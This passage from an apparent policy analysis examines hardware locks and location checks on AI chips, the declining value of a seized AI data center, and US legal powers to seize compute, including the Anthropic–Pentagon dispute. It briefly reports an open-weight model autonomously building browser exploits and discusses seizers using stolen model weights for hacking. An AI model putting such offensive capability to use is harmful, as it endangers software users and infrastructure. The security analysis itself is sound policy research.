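Another proposal, FlexHEG, adds a second processor in a tamper-proof enclosure. This guard processor monitors every instruction and all data entering or leaving the AI chip. If it detects someone breaking in, it can erase its secrets or permanently disable the chip. Ansari thinks one enclosure would be easier to protect than thousands of circuits spread over a chip's surface, though it is again a single point of failure. The guard might also slow the chip down, since all the data must pass through it. Nobody has published an estimate of how large the slowdown would be.

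FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible. They expect strong physical security to take several years and say that early versions may have to compromise on it.

A chip that destroys itself would thwart a seizer more thoroughly than one that needs a license to run. But it would also leave the owner with scrap after a false alarm, or if the seizer later returned the building. With a license, the authorizer can start the chips again when the dispute ends.

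### How soon such chips could exist

Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Here are the ones that bear most on seizure:

| Mechanism | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspectors visiting data centers | Deployable now |
| Software that checks where a chip is | Near-term |
| Off-switches inside the chip | Needs research and development |
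| Guard processor in a tamper-proof enclosure | Needs research and development |
| Disabling chips remotely | Needs research and development; politically speculative |
| Training runs that start only if several parties sign | Speculative |

A sharing agreement would depend most on the least mature mechanisms. Nobody has made Petrie's blocks or the FlexHEG guard, let alone tested them against a physical attack.

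Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls, and that the new chips would take another four years to become widespread enough. If work had started when the survey came out, they would reach that point between late 2031 and spring 2034. Until then, anyone who seized chips would get ones without these locks. Governments can impose a lock only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, and Ansari thinks this leverage could fade by about 2032 or last until about 2036.

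Today's graphics processing units (GPUs), the kind of chip that runs most AI, have some security features. An H100 can check that its firmware carries a valid signature before starting, and can prove to a remote computer what it has loaded. But engineers designed these features to isolate customers of the same cloud company from one another. RAND found, in a passage Ansari quotes, that the features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack." Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated some existing chip protections.

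Whether a lock is good enough depends on who is trying to break it, and Ansari distinguishes three kinds of adversary. Companies that want to avoid fees or reporting rules would mostly look for software flaws, which current techniques can in principle prevent. Well-funded groups without state backing could physically attack some chips. A state has specialized laboratories and could probably break the lock on any single chip, but Ansari considers it economically implausible to do this to thousands. The greater danger from states is a hidden flaw added during design or manufacturing, which would be in every chip.

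Ansari concludes that a lock doesn't have to be unbreakable. Breaking it should cost companies and private groups more than complying. If a state breaks it, the tampering should leave evidence that inspectors can find later, much as nuclear inspectors look for signs of cheating.

This standard is sensible for a treaty that a government might break in secret, but it offers little protection against open seizure. If soldiers have expelled the staff, the owner already knows something is wrong without inspecting the chips. Protection then depends on Ansari's other judgment, that unlocking chips one at a time is too slow and expensive to be worth it. That is plausible, but it is an expert's estimate rather than a test result. Even a good lock might only delay use of the chips, as the nuclear locks in Ukraine would have delayed use of the weapons.

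### Who signs, and what happens if nobody does

Petrie doesn't settle who should authorize the chips, but suggests a national regulator or a group of countries. Whoever authorizes them can stop a lawfully run data center as easily as a stolen one, because a block checks only whether the license is valid.

Petrie recommends protecting the signing keys with quorum keys, encrypted backups in several places, and separate keys for different batches of chips. Separate keys matter because each block's public key is part of its wiring, so nobody can replace it after a theft. If a project divided its chips into twenty equal batches, one stolen key would permanently unlock 5% of them.

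Ansari lists among the unsolved problems what to do when one of a quorum's signatories doesn't respond. With an expiring license, silence has the same effect as refusal. If all nine founders of a project had to sign, a computer failure in one capital could stop the chips in every country.

Chips could also stop when everyone wants them to run, either because an attacker has destroyed the signing keys or because the blocks contain a flaw. Petrie thinks chip designers can manage the risk of flaws as they do for other components. Operators may also worry about the random numbers, which add up to about 10 kilobytes of data leaving the chip. That is a small amount, but some operators keep their data centers off the internet so that no data gets out.

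In a given year, a data center is far more likely to lose power or its network connection than to be seized by soldiers, so the lock would cause problems for its owner long before it provided any benefit.

Ansari also expects countries that import chips to resist a lock that the chipmaking states control. The International Atomic Energy Agency's members let it inspect nuclear plants but never gave it the power to switch them off. FlexHEG's designers doubt that their original idea of chips that enforce the rules automatically is feasible, partly because governments would see it as a violation of their sovereignty. A lock that needs many countries' signatures might be easier to accept, but nobody has worked out such an arrangement in detail.

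### Cryptography that nobody can replace

The cryptography behind a chip's lock may be broken while the chip is still in use. Petrie's main design checks signatures with ECDSA, a well-tested method that quantum computers may one day be able to break. Anyone who broke it could write valid licenses without stealing a key. A bank could replace a broken method with a software update, but the method in these chips is fixed in hardware, so their owner would have to buy new ones.

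Methods meant to resist quantum computers are newer and less tested. On 3 December 2026, after new research on lattice cryptography, one family of these methods, the US standards agency NIST said it remained confident in its standards. That is reassuring for software, which can be updated if NIST revises its assessment, but a chip designer has to choose a method years before the chip goes on sale and cannot change it afterwards.

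Petrie's answer is to put several kinds of block on each chip. Some would use quantum-resistant signatures, and others would share a secret key with the authorizer, an older technique that quantum computers threaten less. Sharing keys gives up an advantage of the main design, which keeps no secrets on the chip. Each block would need its own key, so that learning one didn't unlock the rest, and the authorizer would need a copy of every key. For a million chips with 10,000 of these blocks each, the keys would come to about 320 gigabytes. They would fit on a laptop, which would make them easy for the authorizer to store but also easy for a thief to carry off.

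Another type of block uses no cryptography. It holds 10,000 secret bits, and the authorizer has a copy. Each license must contain the correct values of 50 bits that the block selects at random. Because each license reveals a little of the secret, Petrie would renew these blocks monthly instead of daily. After five years, up to half the secret could be exposed, but forging a license would still take about a year.

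Mixing the types helps only if no single type makes up so many of the blocks that breaking it would defeat the lock. If 60% of the blocks used ECDSA and a seizer had to defeat just over half of all the blocks, one mathematical breakthrough against ECDSA would be enough.

### Location checks and the dispute over kill switches

Politicians in Washington worry mainly about smuggling, and most of their proposals would locate a chip rather than disable it. A bipartisan group introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make manufacturers track exported AI chips. That version also left open the possibility of remote kill switches, according to Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*.

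A House committee passed its own version in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism that can show whether someone has diverted exported chips. Rehman (2026) notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the mechanism could be as simple as periodic inspections. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, argues that inspections have to be random, because anyone who expects an inspector can move the evidence first.

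By November the bill had a good chance of becoming law. The US government suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore-based partner of Nvidia, of helping China obtain restricted chips, which had strengthened calls for tighter controls. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) reports that lawmakers were pressing for at least four bills on chip exports and that Republicans wanted to attach new restrictions to the annual defense bill, which Congress has to pass. Negotiations were still going on in early December.

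The toughest option in the Chip Security Act is to locate chips by timing their replies to signals. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip answers a trusted server in Oslo within two milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 600 kilometers there and back, so the chip is no more than 300 kilometers away. A study that Ansari cites estimates that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

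The industry has been inconsistent about whether this would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that of course they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from a research center at Georgetown University, treats location checks as a leading proposal for enforcing export controls.

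On 30 November Nvidia adopted a form of tracking without waiting for Congress. It will require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system already covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location partly from signal delays. The Commerce Department will be able to use the results in audits, according to Prokerala's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026). Three days later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

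Location checks would do little about a seizure. If soldiers take over a data center and leave the chips where they are, the chips will still pass the check. If the soldiers cut the network cable, the owner will notice that the chips have stopped responding, but the chips will go on working. The check could restrain a seizer only if a chip stopped working whenever it failed to prove its location. Some researchers have proposed this kind of kill switch, which they call "region locking".

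Nvidia publicly opposed kill switches in August 2025, when its chief security officer, David Reber, published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. It argues that a remote switch in hardware would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. Reber points out that Nvidia's chips are also in medical scanners and air-traffic radar. His main precedent is the Clipper Chip of 1993, an encryption chip that gave the US government a way to read users' messages. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its existence undermined users' confidence.

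Petrie's design avoids part of this criticism, because it is public and defeating one circuit would not unlock the chip. But one faulty circuit might be enough to stop the chip from working, and Reber's warning about single points of failure also applies to the signing keys, particularly if one government holds them all. Reber compares such locks to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake. Customers would have the same objection however many locks the chip had.

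Reber accepts software that customers choose and control. Fleet Intelligence fits that description less well now that some customers have to use it. *NVIDIA เตรียมปรับข้อบังคับชิป พร้อมติดตามตำแหน่งจากระยะไกล* (2026), from the Thai news site PostToday, reports that Nvidia is also preparing a system to shut chips down remotely. That would reverse the position Reber took in 2025, but the report is unconfirmed.

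In 2025, after Washington lifted its restrictions on sales of Nvidia's H20 chip, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain whether the chip had a backdoor, according to PC Gamer's *There is no such thing as a good secret backdoor*. Nvidia denied that it did, but as with the F-35, a seller's denial is weak evidence, and the buyer would find it hard to rule out a backdoor without the full design.

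An openly announced lock would give buyers more to check. Petrie suggests auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of finished chips to look for unauthorized changes. Partners in a shared project could insist on these checks before paying for the chips. China might also be able to confirm that a chip contained only the announced lock, but it would still have to decide whether to buy a chip that foreigners could let expire.

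## What a seized AI data center is worth over time

The AI chips now in service have no such lock. Anyone who seized a working data center could run it for as long as they had electricity and people who understood the machines. But unlike a seized oil field, which can produce for decades, the data center would soon fall behind because everyone else keeps buying more and better chips.

### The seized cluster

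Suppose a host state seizes a data center with 100,000 current AI chips, and the suppliers stop sending parts, updates and engineers in response. The research group Epoch AI measures AI chips in equivalents of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. It rates Google's TPUv7 at about 2.3 H100s, based on theoretical peak speed. Nvidia's Blackwell chips are similar, so the host has captured the equivalent of about 230,000 H100s.

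This would have been the largest AI data center in the world in early 2025. Colossus 1 in Tennessee held the record that February, with the equivalent of 200,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI, the record has doubled every seven months since 2024.

The world total is harder to estimate. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that the 60 or so biggest sites have the equivalent of 12 million H100s, or about 27% of the world's AI compute. That implies a total of about 44 million, of which the seized cluster would be 0.5%. The total may be too high, since some of those sites were still under construction. Epoch AI also estimated that 3.4 million Nvidia GB200 and GB300 chips made up roughly 40% of the world's supply at the end of 2025. By that estimate, 100,000 of them were 1.2% of the total then and perhaps 0.7% by mid-2026. The host would have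 had to seize between 140,000 and 190,000 chips to hold 1% in mid-2026.

Each chip draws around 1,000 watts, and a whole site draws roughly twice as much as its chips, so the host has to supply about 200 megawatts. A state that controls its own power grid can probably manage this, though perhaps by leaving less power for other customers.

### Parts, software and engineers

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, including 148 from faulty chips and 72 from the chips' memory. If each of those 220 faults had ruined a chip, the failure rate would have been about 9% a year. Some of the chips probably worked again after a restart, so 9% may be too high for permanent failures. But a seizer's failure rate could be higher than Meta's, because Meta's chips were fairly new and had a full maintenance staff. At 9%, the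 seizer would lose 9,000 chips in the first year.

Interruptions are a bigger problem for training than for running a finished model, because each copy of a finished model needs relatively few chips and one failure leaves the other copies running. Meta's training run stopped about every three hours, but Meta still spent more than 90% of the time on useful training because its engineers had built software that found faults and restarted the run quickly. At the same rate per chip, a training run on 100,000 chips would stop every half hour. A seizer whose engineers had fled might lose much more time to these stops than Meta did.

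Nvidia sells many of its current chips in racks of 72, so the site would have about 1,400 racks. Technicians could strip broken racks for parts to repair others, as Iran did with its F-14s. The racks are liquid-cooled, and a broken pump could stop many of them at once. But several manufacturers make pumps, chillers and transformers, and a state under sanctions could probably buy replacements. It might also find more chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025.

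Most programs for Nvidia's chips rely on CUDA, the company's own software, and the copy already on the machines would keep working without Nvidia's help. The seizer could not fix bugs in the chips' firmware, because the chips accept only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Much of the other software for running models is free. In a test of how well chips run AI agents, SemiAnalysis explains that long conversations fill a chip's fast memory and that software has to move the overflow efficiently to slower memory. The tools it lists for this include vLLM and SGLang, which anyone can download.

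The seizer would mainly miss out on later software improvements. According to Fortune (2025), analysts at Alpine Macro, an investment research firm, found that newer software can make Nvidia's five-year-old A100 chip two to three times faster than it was at first. This is a gain of 15 to 25% a year over five years. The seizer would probably still get some of this gain from free software.

### A shrinking share of the world's compute

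The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026). A seizer's share depends on all the chips in service, not just those newly sold. If sales keep growing at this rate, the total will eventually grow at the same rate, because most of the chips in service will be recent. The two rates are already close. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), finds that total capacity grew 2.6-fold in the latest year.

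If capacity grows by a factor g each year and a fraction f of the seized chips fails, a share s becomes

s × ((1 − f)/g)ᵗ

after t years. The table starts from a share of 1%, so the values for the 100,000 chips would be roughly half to three quarters as large.

| Years after seizure | Capacity grows 2.5-fold, no failures | Same growth, 9% of chips fail a year | Capacity grows 4.6-fold, no failures |
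|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.40% | 0.36% | 0.22% |
| 2 | 0.16% | 0.13% | 0.047% |
| 3 | 0.064% | 0.048% | 0.010% |

Growth in the world's computing capacity reduces the seized data center's share much more than broken chips do. The last column uses Li's estimate of the capacity to run AI agents, which grew faster than raw computing power because newer chips also have better memory and faster links to each other. Epoch AI expects that pace to slow.

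Growth in total capacity might slow too. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so the latest 2.6-fold growth is already a little slower. It also sees signs of a further slowdown in sales, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next chips. If capacity grew 1.5-fold a year, a 1% share would fall to 0.3% after three years.

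A seizer that wanted to compete with a leading AI company would fall behind faster. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had compute equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, roughly seven times the seized cluster, and found that its compute had grown around fourfold a year. At that rate, OpenAI would have about 28 times as much compute as the seizer after one year and more than 100 times after two.

The same problem appears in training time. Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, the most for any known model at the time. An H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second. Running at a third of that speed, the seized cluster could repeat the training run in about 38 days. But frontier training runs have grown about fivefold a year. After one year of that growth, a frontier run would take the cluster six months, and after two years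 it would take more than two and a half years.

Chip designs stay in use at the frontier for years. Epoch AI studied five designs and found that the median time from a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years, with a range of 2.3 to 4.5. The B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, came out in 2024, so companies may train leading models on it until about 2028. But they will have to connect far more B200s to do so, which someone who seized a fixed number of chips can't do.

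### Why old chips keep earning

Investors have argued about how long AI chips last because it affects tech companies' profits. The big cloud companies usually assume four to six years, according to *The Economist*, as cited by The Chip Letter, a semiconductor newsletter. Others think two to three is more realistic. The investor Michael Burry calls the longer estimates "one of the most common frauds in the modern era" and thinks they will hide $176 billion of depreciation between 2026 and 2028. AFP's *AI's $400 bn problem* (2025) describes the fear that tech companies, which spent some $400 billion on chips and data centers in 2025, have been too optimistic about how long the chips will last.

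Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November 2025 that chips the company shipped six years earlier were still running at full utilization, according to *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025). Kress has an interest in saying this because Nvidia sells chips, and a chip in full use may still earn very little. According to Epoch AI's sales data, an A100 does only about a seventh as much 8-bit arithmetic as a TPUv7, but Alpine Macro found that demand for older chips remained strong because so many people were using chatbots.

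Burry's objection matters to companies that have to recover what they paid. A seizer paid nothing for the chips, so it can profit from running them even if they lose value too quickly for an ordinary buyer to recover the purchase price. Renting an H100 typically cost $2 to $3 an hour in 2025. At $2, a year's use of the whole cluster would be worth about $4 billion, while the electricity would cost about $140 million at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Even if the rental value fell 40% a year, it would stay above the electricity bill for more than six years. Staff and repair costs would shorten that period somewhat. The seizer might also have trouble finding paying customers, since many would avoid a stolen data center, but it could use the chips itself.

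Better algorithms also make old chips more useful. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds a similar exponential decline in the prices customers pay. Better chips and price competition explain some of this, so the seized cluster would get only part of the benefit. But the gains from smaller and more efficient models could easily outweigh a 9% loss of chips. A seizer could download new models whose weights are public and run them without the owner's help.

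The cluster may be able to do more work every year even as its share in the table falls, because everyone else can use the same algorithms on a growing number of chips. A health ministry that wants to translate medical records cares how much work the cluster can do, while an army in a race with another army cares more about the share.

The share is also a larger addition for a country with little compute. About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Half a percent of the world's compute is therefore about 5% of China's, and it would be more than many other countries already had.

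### Cooperation against seizure

Suppose the host receives benefits worth 1 a year if it leaves the site alone, perhaps in taxes, jobs and access to the compute. It values next year's benefits at 0.9 of this year's, as in the oil-field example. Cooperation is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in all. After a seizure it gets v in the first year, and the yearly value falls 40% a year after that. This is a guess between the 60% annual fall in the cluster's share and the 9% loss from failures alone. Each year's value then counts for 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 of the year before, so seizure is worth

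v + 0.54v + 0.54²v + … = v/(1 − 0.54) ≈ 2.17v.

For seizure to match cooperation, v has to be about 4.6, meaning the first year after the seizure must be worth almost five years of cooperation, even if nobody punishes the host. An immediate penalty worth 2 would raise the required v to about 5.5.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | First-year value needed for seizure to match cooperation |
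|---|---|
| None | 4.6 |
| Value falls 64% a year, like the share after growth and failures | 6.7 |
| The owner keeps adding chips, so cooperation pays 5% more each year | 8.4 |
| A lock keeps the host from using the chips for a year | 8.5 |
| Value falls only 9% a year, from failures | 1.8 |
| The host is impatient, with a discount factor of 0.5 | 1.4 |
| The owner would leave after three years anyway | 1.2 |

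How easily v could reach 4.6 depends on the host's share under the original deal. Suppose that share is a fifth of the site's benefits. If the host could run the site as well as the owner, it would get five times as much in the first year after a seizure, and seizure would be worth about 10.9, slightly more than cooperation. If losing the engineers and the supplier's help cut output by 30%, v would be 3.5 and seizure would be worth 7.6, less than cooperation. In this example, a host with a share above about 22% would do better to cooperate even if it could run the site as well as the owner.

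An impatient government poses a greater risk to the owner, because 46% of the seized site's total value comes in the first year. Such a government might also give less weight to the new chips it would lose later.

Locks are also more useful on AI chips than they were on Ukraine's missiles, because the chips lose value quickly while engineers work on the lock. With an 18-month delay, a patient government would lose about 60% of the seized data center's value, compared with 15% for the missiles.

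### When a few months are enough

All of this assumes that the cluster provides benefits year after year. A seizer might instead want to do one thing quickly with the captured model, in which case it would hardly matter that the chips were out of date three years later.

If the seizer gets readable weights for one of the best models, the weights are worth most on the first day. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models in hacking ability. So for about half a year, the seizer would have a better hacking tool than anyone could download. A lock on the weights that held for seven months would remove most of that advantage.

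Half a year may be plenty of time for hacking. Epoch AI's researchers had the open-weight model GLM 5.3 attack six recent versions of the Firefox browser. It built a working attack on each for about $1,000, without human help. A captured model would presumably do better, and at that cost, hacking would need only a tiny fraction of the 100,000 chips. The seizer could still benefit from stolen files or a damaged power grid long after free models had caught up.

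A short lead is also worth more when AI improves quickly. METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* (Linford, 2026) treats the finding as a sign of a wider change. METR thinks most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research, and whoever seizes a data center might hope to use AI the same way.

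In a second study that November, METR found that the length of tasks that AI models can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model six months ahead can do tasks about 3.2 times as long. At METR's earlier estimate of a doubling about every seven months, the same lead would have meant tasks 1.8 times as long. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities also rose almost twice as fast over the latest two years it measured as over the previous two.

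But rapid progress helps the owner too. The seizer has a copy of the weights, and the owner presumably has another copy elsewhere, along with its researchers and most of its compute. On the first day the seizer can at best match the owner, though it may be far ahead of everyone else. Six months later the owner might have a model that handles tasks three times as long, while the seizer would still have the model it seized unless it could do its own research.

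The captured model could do some of that research, but probably not all of it. In November 2026 Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work, and none met its standard for employees on any task (*Our latest work*). The models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts. Whoever seized the data center would still need skilled researchers to choose the experiments and judge the results, and those researchers may be the first to leave. METR's estimate describes what Anthropic achieved with its own staff and computers, so it may be a poor guide to what soldiers could do with a copy of the weights.

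Suppose early possession has a probability p of giving the seizer a lasting benefit worth B, such as a military advantage or a secret that changes a war. Seizure is then worth 2.17v + pB, where v is the site's value in its first year. If v is 2, the ordinary benefits come to about 4.3, far less than the 10 from cooperation. But if B is 100, a 6% chance of gaining it is enough to make seizure worth more than cooperation.

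Nobody has a good estimate of p or B. A government that believes AI will soon determine who dominates the world may think both are large. Knowing that its share of compute will fall to 0.064% in three years would not deter such a government, because it expects the outcome to be settled by then.

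## Seizure by the home government in the United States

A foreign host could seize one or a few data centers, but only the US government could seize most of the world's AI compute. President Truman seized the steel industry in 1952, and the courts made him give it back. Whether courts could reverse a seizure of AI compute depends partly on who owns the chips, who runs them and who has copies of the model weights.

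### Where the chips are and who owns them

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, about 72% of AI compute is in the United States, 10% is in China, and roughly 18% is in all other countries combined.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Google alone owned about a quarter. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, but that figure leaves out smuggled chips. The American share is about the same by location as by ownership, but this is a coincidence, because the five companies keep some of their chips abroad and other firms own chips in the United States.

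The companies that train the best-known models often own few chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) finds that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the compute they use. In December 2025, Anthropic used the equivalent of about 1.2 million H100s. Soldiers who occupied Anthropic's offices would find researchers and perhaps a way to get the weights, but the chips would be in buildings that belong to Amazon, Google and others.

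The largest sites are also American. The table ranks them by the electrical power available to their computers, using data from Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

| Site | Power in November 2026 | Planned power |
|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, used by Anthropic) | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceX) | 946 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
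| Stargate Abilene, Texas (used by OpenAI) | 824 MW | Not among the five largest planned |

Estimates like these are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the first two could easily be in the opposite order. The five largest planned sites are all in the United States too. Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

The US government can also give orders to American companies that run data centers abroad. In the projects outside the United States that Richardson and colleagues catalogued, American companies operated 56% of the AI-related investment by value. If the same share applied to the 18% of compute outside the United States and China, the US government would have some legal hold over about another 10% of the world's compute. This estimate is crude because the catalogue ends in 2024 and includes unbuilt sites.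 Host countries would also have custody of the data centers and could stop American operators from obeying.

The United States could physically seize about seven times as much compute as China could. A plan to restrain whoever might seize AI compute therefore has to work against the American government, or it leaves most of the compute unprotected.

### The steel mills, 1952

On the evening of 8 April 1952, hours before a national steel strike was due to begin, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. American troops were fighting in Korea, and Truman said a shutdown would endanger them. The companies would pay the raise recommended by a federal wage board only if the government let them charge more for steel.

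Sawyer appointed the companies' own presidents to run the mills for the government, and they did so under protest. He sent no soldiers. The union supported the seizure, so its members kept working.

The companies sued at once. On 29 April a federal judge, David Pine, ruled for them, and the steelworkers walked out. An appeals court put Pine's ruling on hold the next day. When the Supreme Court took the case on 3 May, it let the government keep the mills for the time being but barred Sawyer from changing wages unless the companies and the union agreed. The restriction mattered because Sawyer had been about to impose a raise that the companies would have found very hard to reverse later.

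On 2 June the court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that Truman had no power to take the mills. He returned them the same day, 55 days after seizing them. The strike resumed and lasted 53 days.

Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that seizing the mills amounted to making law, which is Congress's job. Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson. He thought a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's wishes. In 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents a general power to seize plants during strikes and rejected the idea, so Truman was in the weakest position.

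*Youngstown* is the best example of formal authority prevailing over physical power. Truman commanded the army and the Supreme Court had no force of its own, yet he returned the steel mills when it ruled against him. But obeying was fairly easy for him. He wanted steel production to continue and had no use for the mills themselves, and another law allowed him to ask a court to delay the strike for 80 days. Much of Congress and the press had turned against him. The same executives had run the mills throughout the seizure, so returning them was simple.

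Truman chose to obey the ruling, but he could not have defied the court alone. Sawyer and the company presidents taking his orders would have had to ignore the ruling too. If they had obeyed it instead, Truman would have needed soldiers to run the blast furnaces. A government controls an asset through many people, most of whom follow orders partly because they think the orders are lawful. A court ruling can therefore weaken a president's control over an asset even if the president doesn't care about the law.

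In April 1944, the government seized the retailer Montgomery Ward after its chairman, Sewell Avery, refused to follow a wartime labor order, and soldiers carried him out of his office. The government returned the business but seized many of its stores again that December. A federal judge ruled the second seizure illegal a month later, but the army kept the stores during the appeal, which the government won, and returned them only in October 1945, after the war. Even a company that wins a ruling against a seizure can lose the use of its property for as long as the government needs it.

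### The Defense Production Act and emergency powers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 originally allowed the President to requisition equipment and materials, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Under the act, the government can still require companies to accept contracts needed for national defense and fill them before other customers' orders. Willful refusal is a crime. The government can also make loans, install its own equipment in private factories and demand information. In 2023 President Biden used the power to demand information to order companies to report their largest AI training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

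These powers are better suited to chips than to models. Suppose the Pentagon ordered Amazon to give it priority use of the computers at New Carlisle. Amazon would still own and run the site and would be paid its normal price, but Anthropic could lose the compute it was renting. Under the act, a supplier is not liable for damages when it breaks a contract to comply with a government order. The government could take much of an AI company's compute without entering a building or dealing with the company.

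It is much less clear that the act lets the government decide how a model may be used or how it behaves. The Commerce Department's rules generally allow a supplier to reject an order if the buyer won't accept the supplier's regular terms of sale or orders something it doesn't supply. An AI company could argue that its usage limits are regular terms, and that a model retrained without safeguards is a product it has never sold. The government could reply that it wants the existing model and only objects to a clause in the contract. The rules also let Commerce direct a supplier to accept an order it could otherwise reject. The company might also argue that training a model to give particular answers is speech, which the First Amendment stops the government from compelling. No court seems to have settled any of these points.

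Some older laws go further. Under the Selective Service Act of 1948, the President can place a compulsory order for the armed forces and, if a plant's owner refuses to fill it, take possession of the plant and pay compensation. Truman's lawyers didn't rely on this law in 1952 because he had not followed its procedure, but a later president could follow it. The Communications Act of 1934 lets the President take control of wire communication facilities once he proclaims a state or threat of war. Nobody knows whether a court would treat a data center as a plant making "articles or materials", or as a communication facility.

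Declaring a national emergency does not by itself allow the government to take over companies. It activates powers that Congress has put in other laws, and the president must specify which of those laws he is using. The one presidents use most often, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, lets them block dealings in property in which foreigners have an interest. Selling shares in an AI company to foreign governments, as Bostrom suggests, might make it easier for the government to use this law against the company.

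### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In fall 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to make its models available "for all lawful uses." Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance that AI makes possible. The department held that the military, not a private company, should decide which lawful uses of a tool are acceptable.

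The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company three days to accept. Hegseth said that if it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off from the government. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare Anthropic essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

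On 26 February Amodei publicly refused. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions but said the company "cannot in good conscience" give it the access it wanted. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company didn't help during the phase-out. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and barred defense contractors from doing any business with it. Anthropic was formally designated a supply chain risk on 3 March.

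The Pentagon could have broken the two limits without help. They were only contractual, and the court found that Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the military used the model. Once a copy was running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic could not change it or shut it down. The Pentagon had custody of the model in practice, but it still spent months negotiating over a clause it could have ignored.

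The Pentagon may have done so because officials and contractors generally don't want to break contracts, and because it also wanted future models. A deployed copy of Claude doesn't improve, so the Pentagon has to get each new version from Anthropic. That gave Anthropic some bargaining power, but not much, since Hegseth could point to other suppliers that had never raised such objections.

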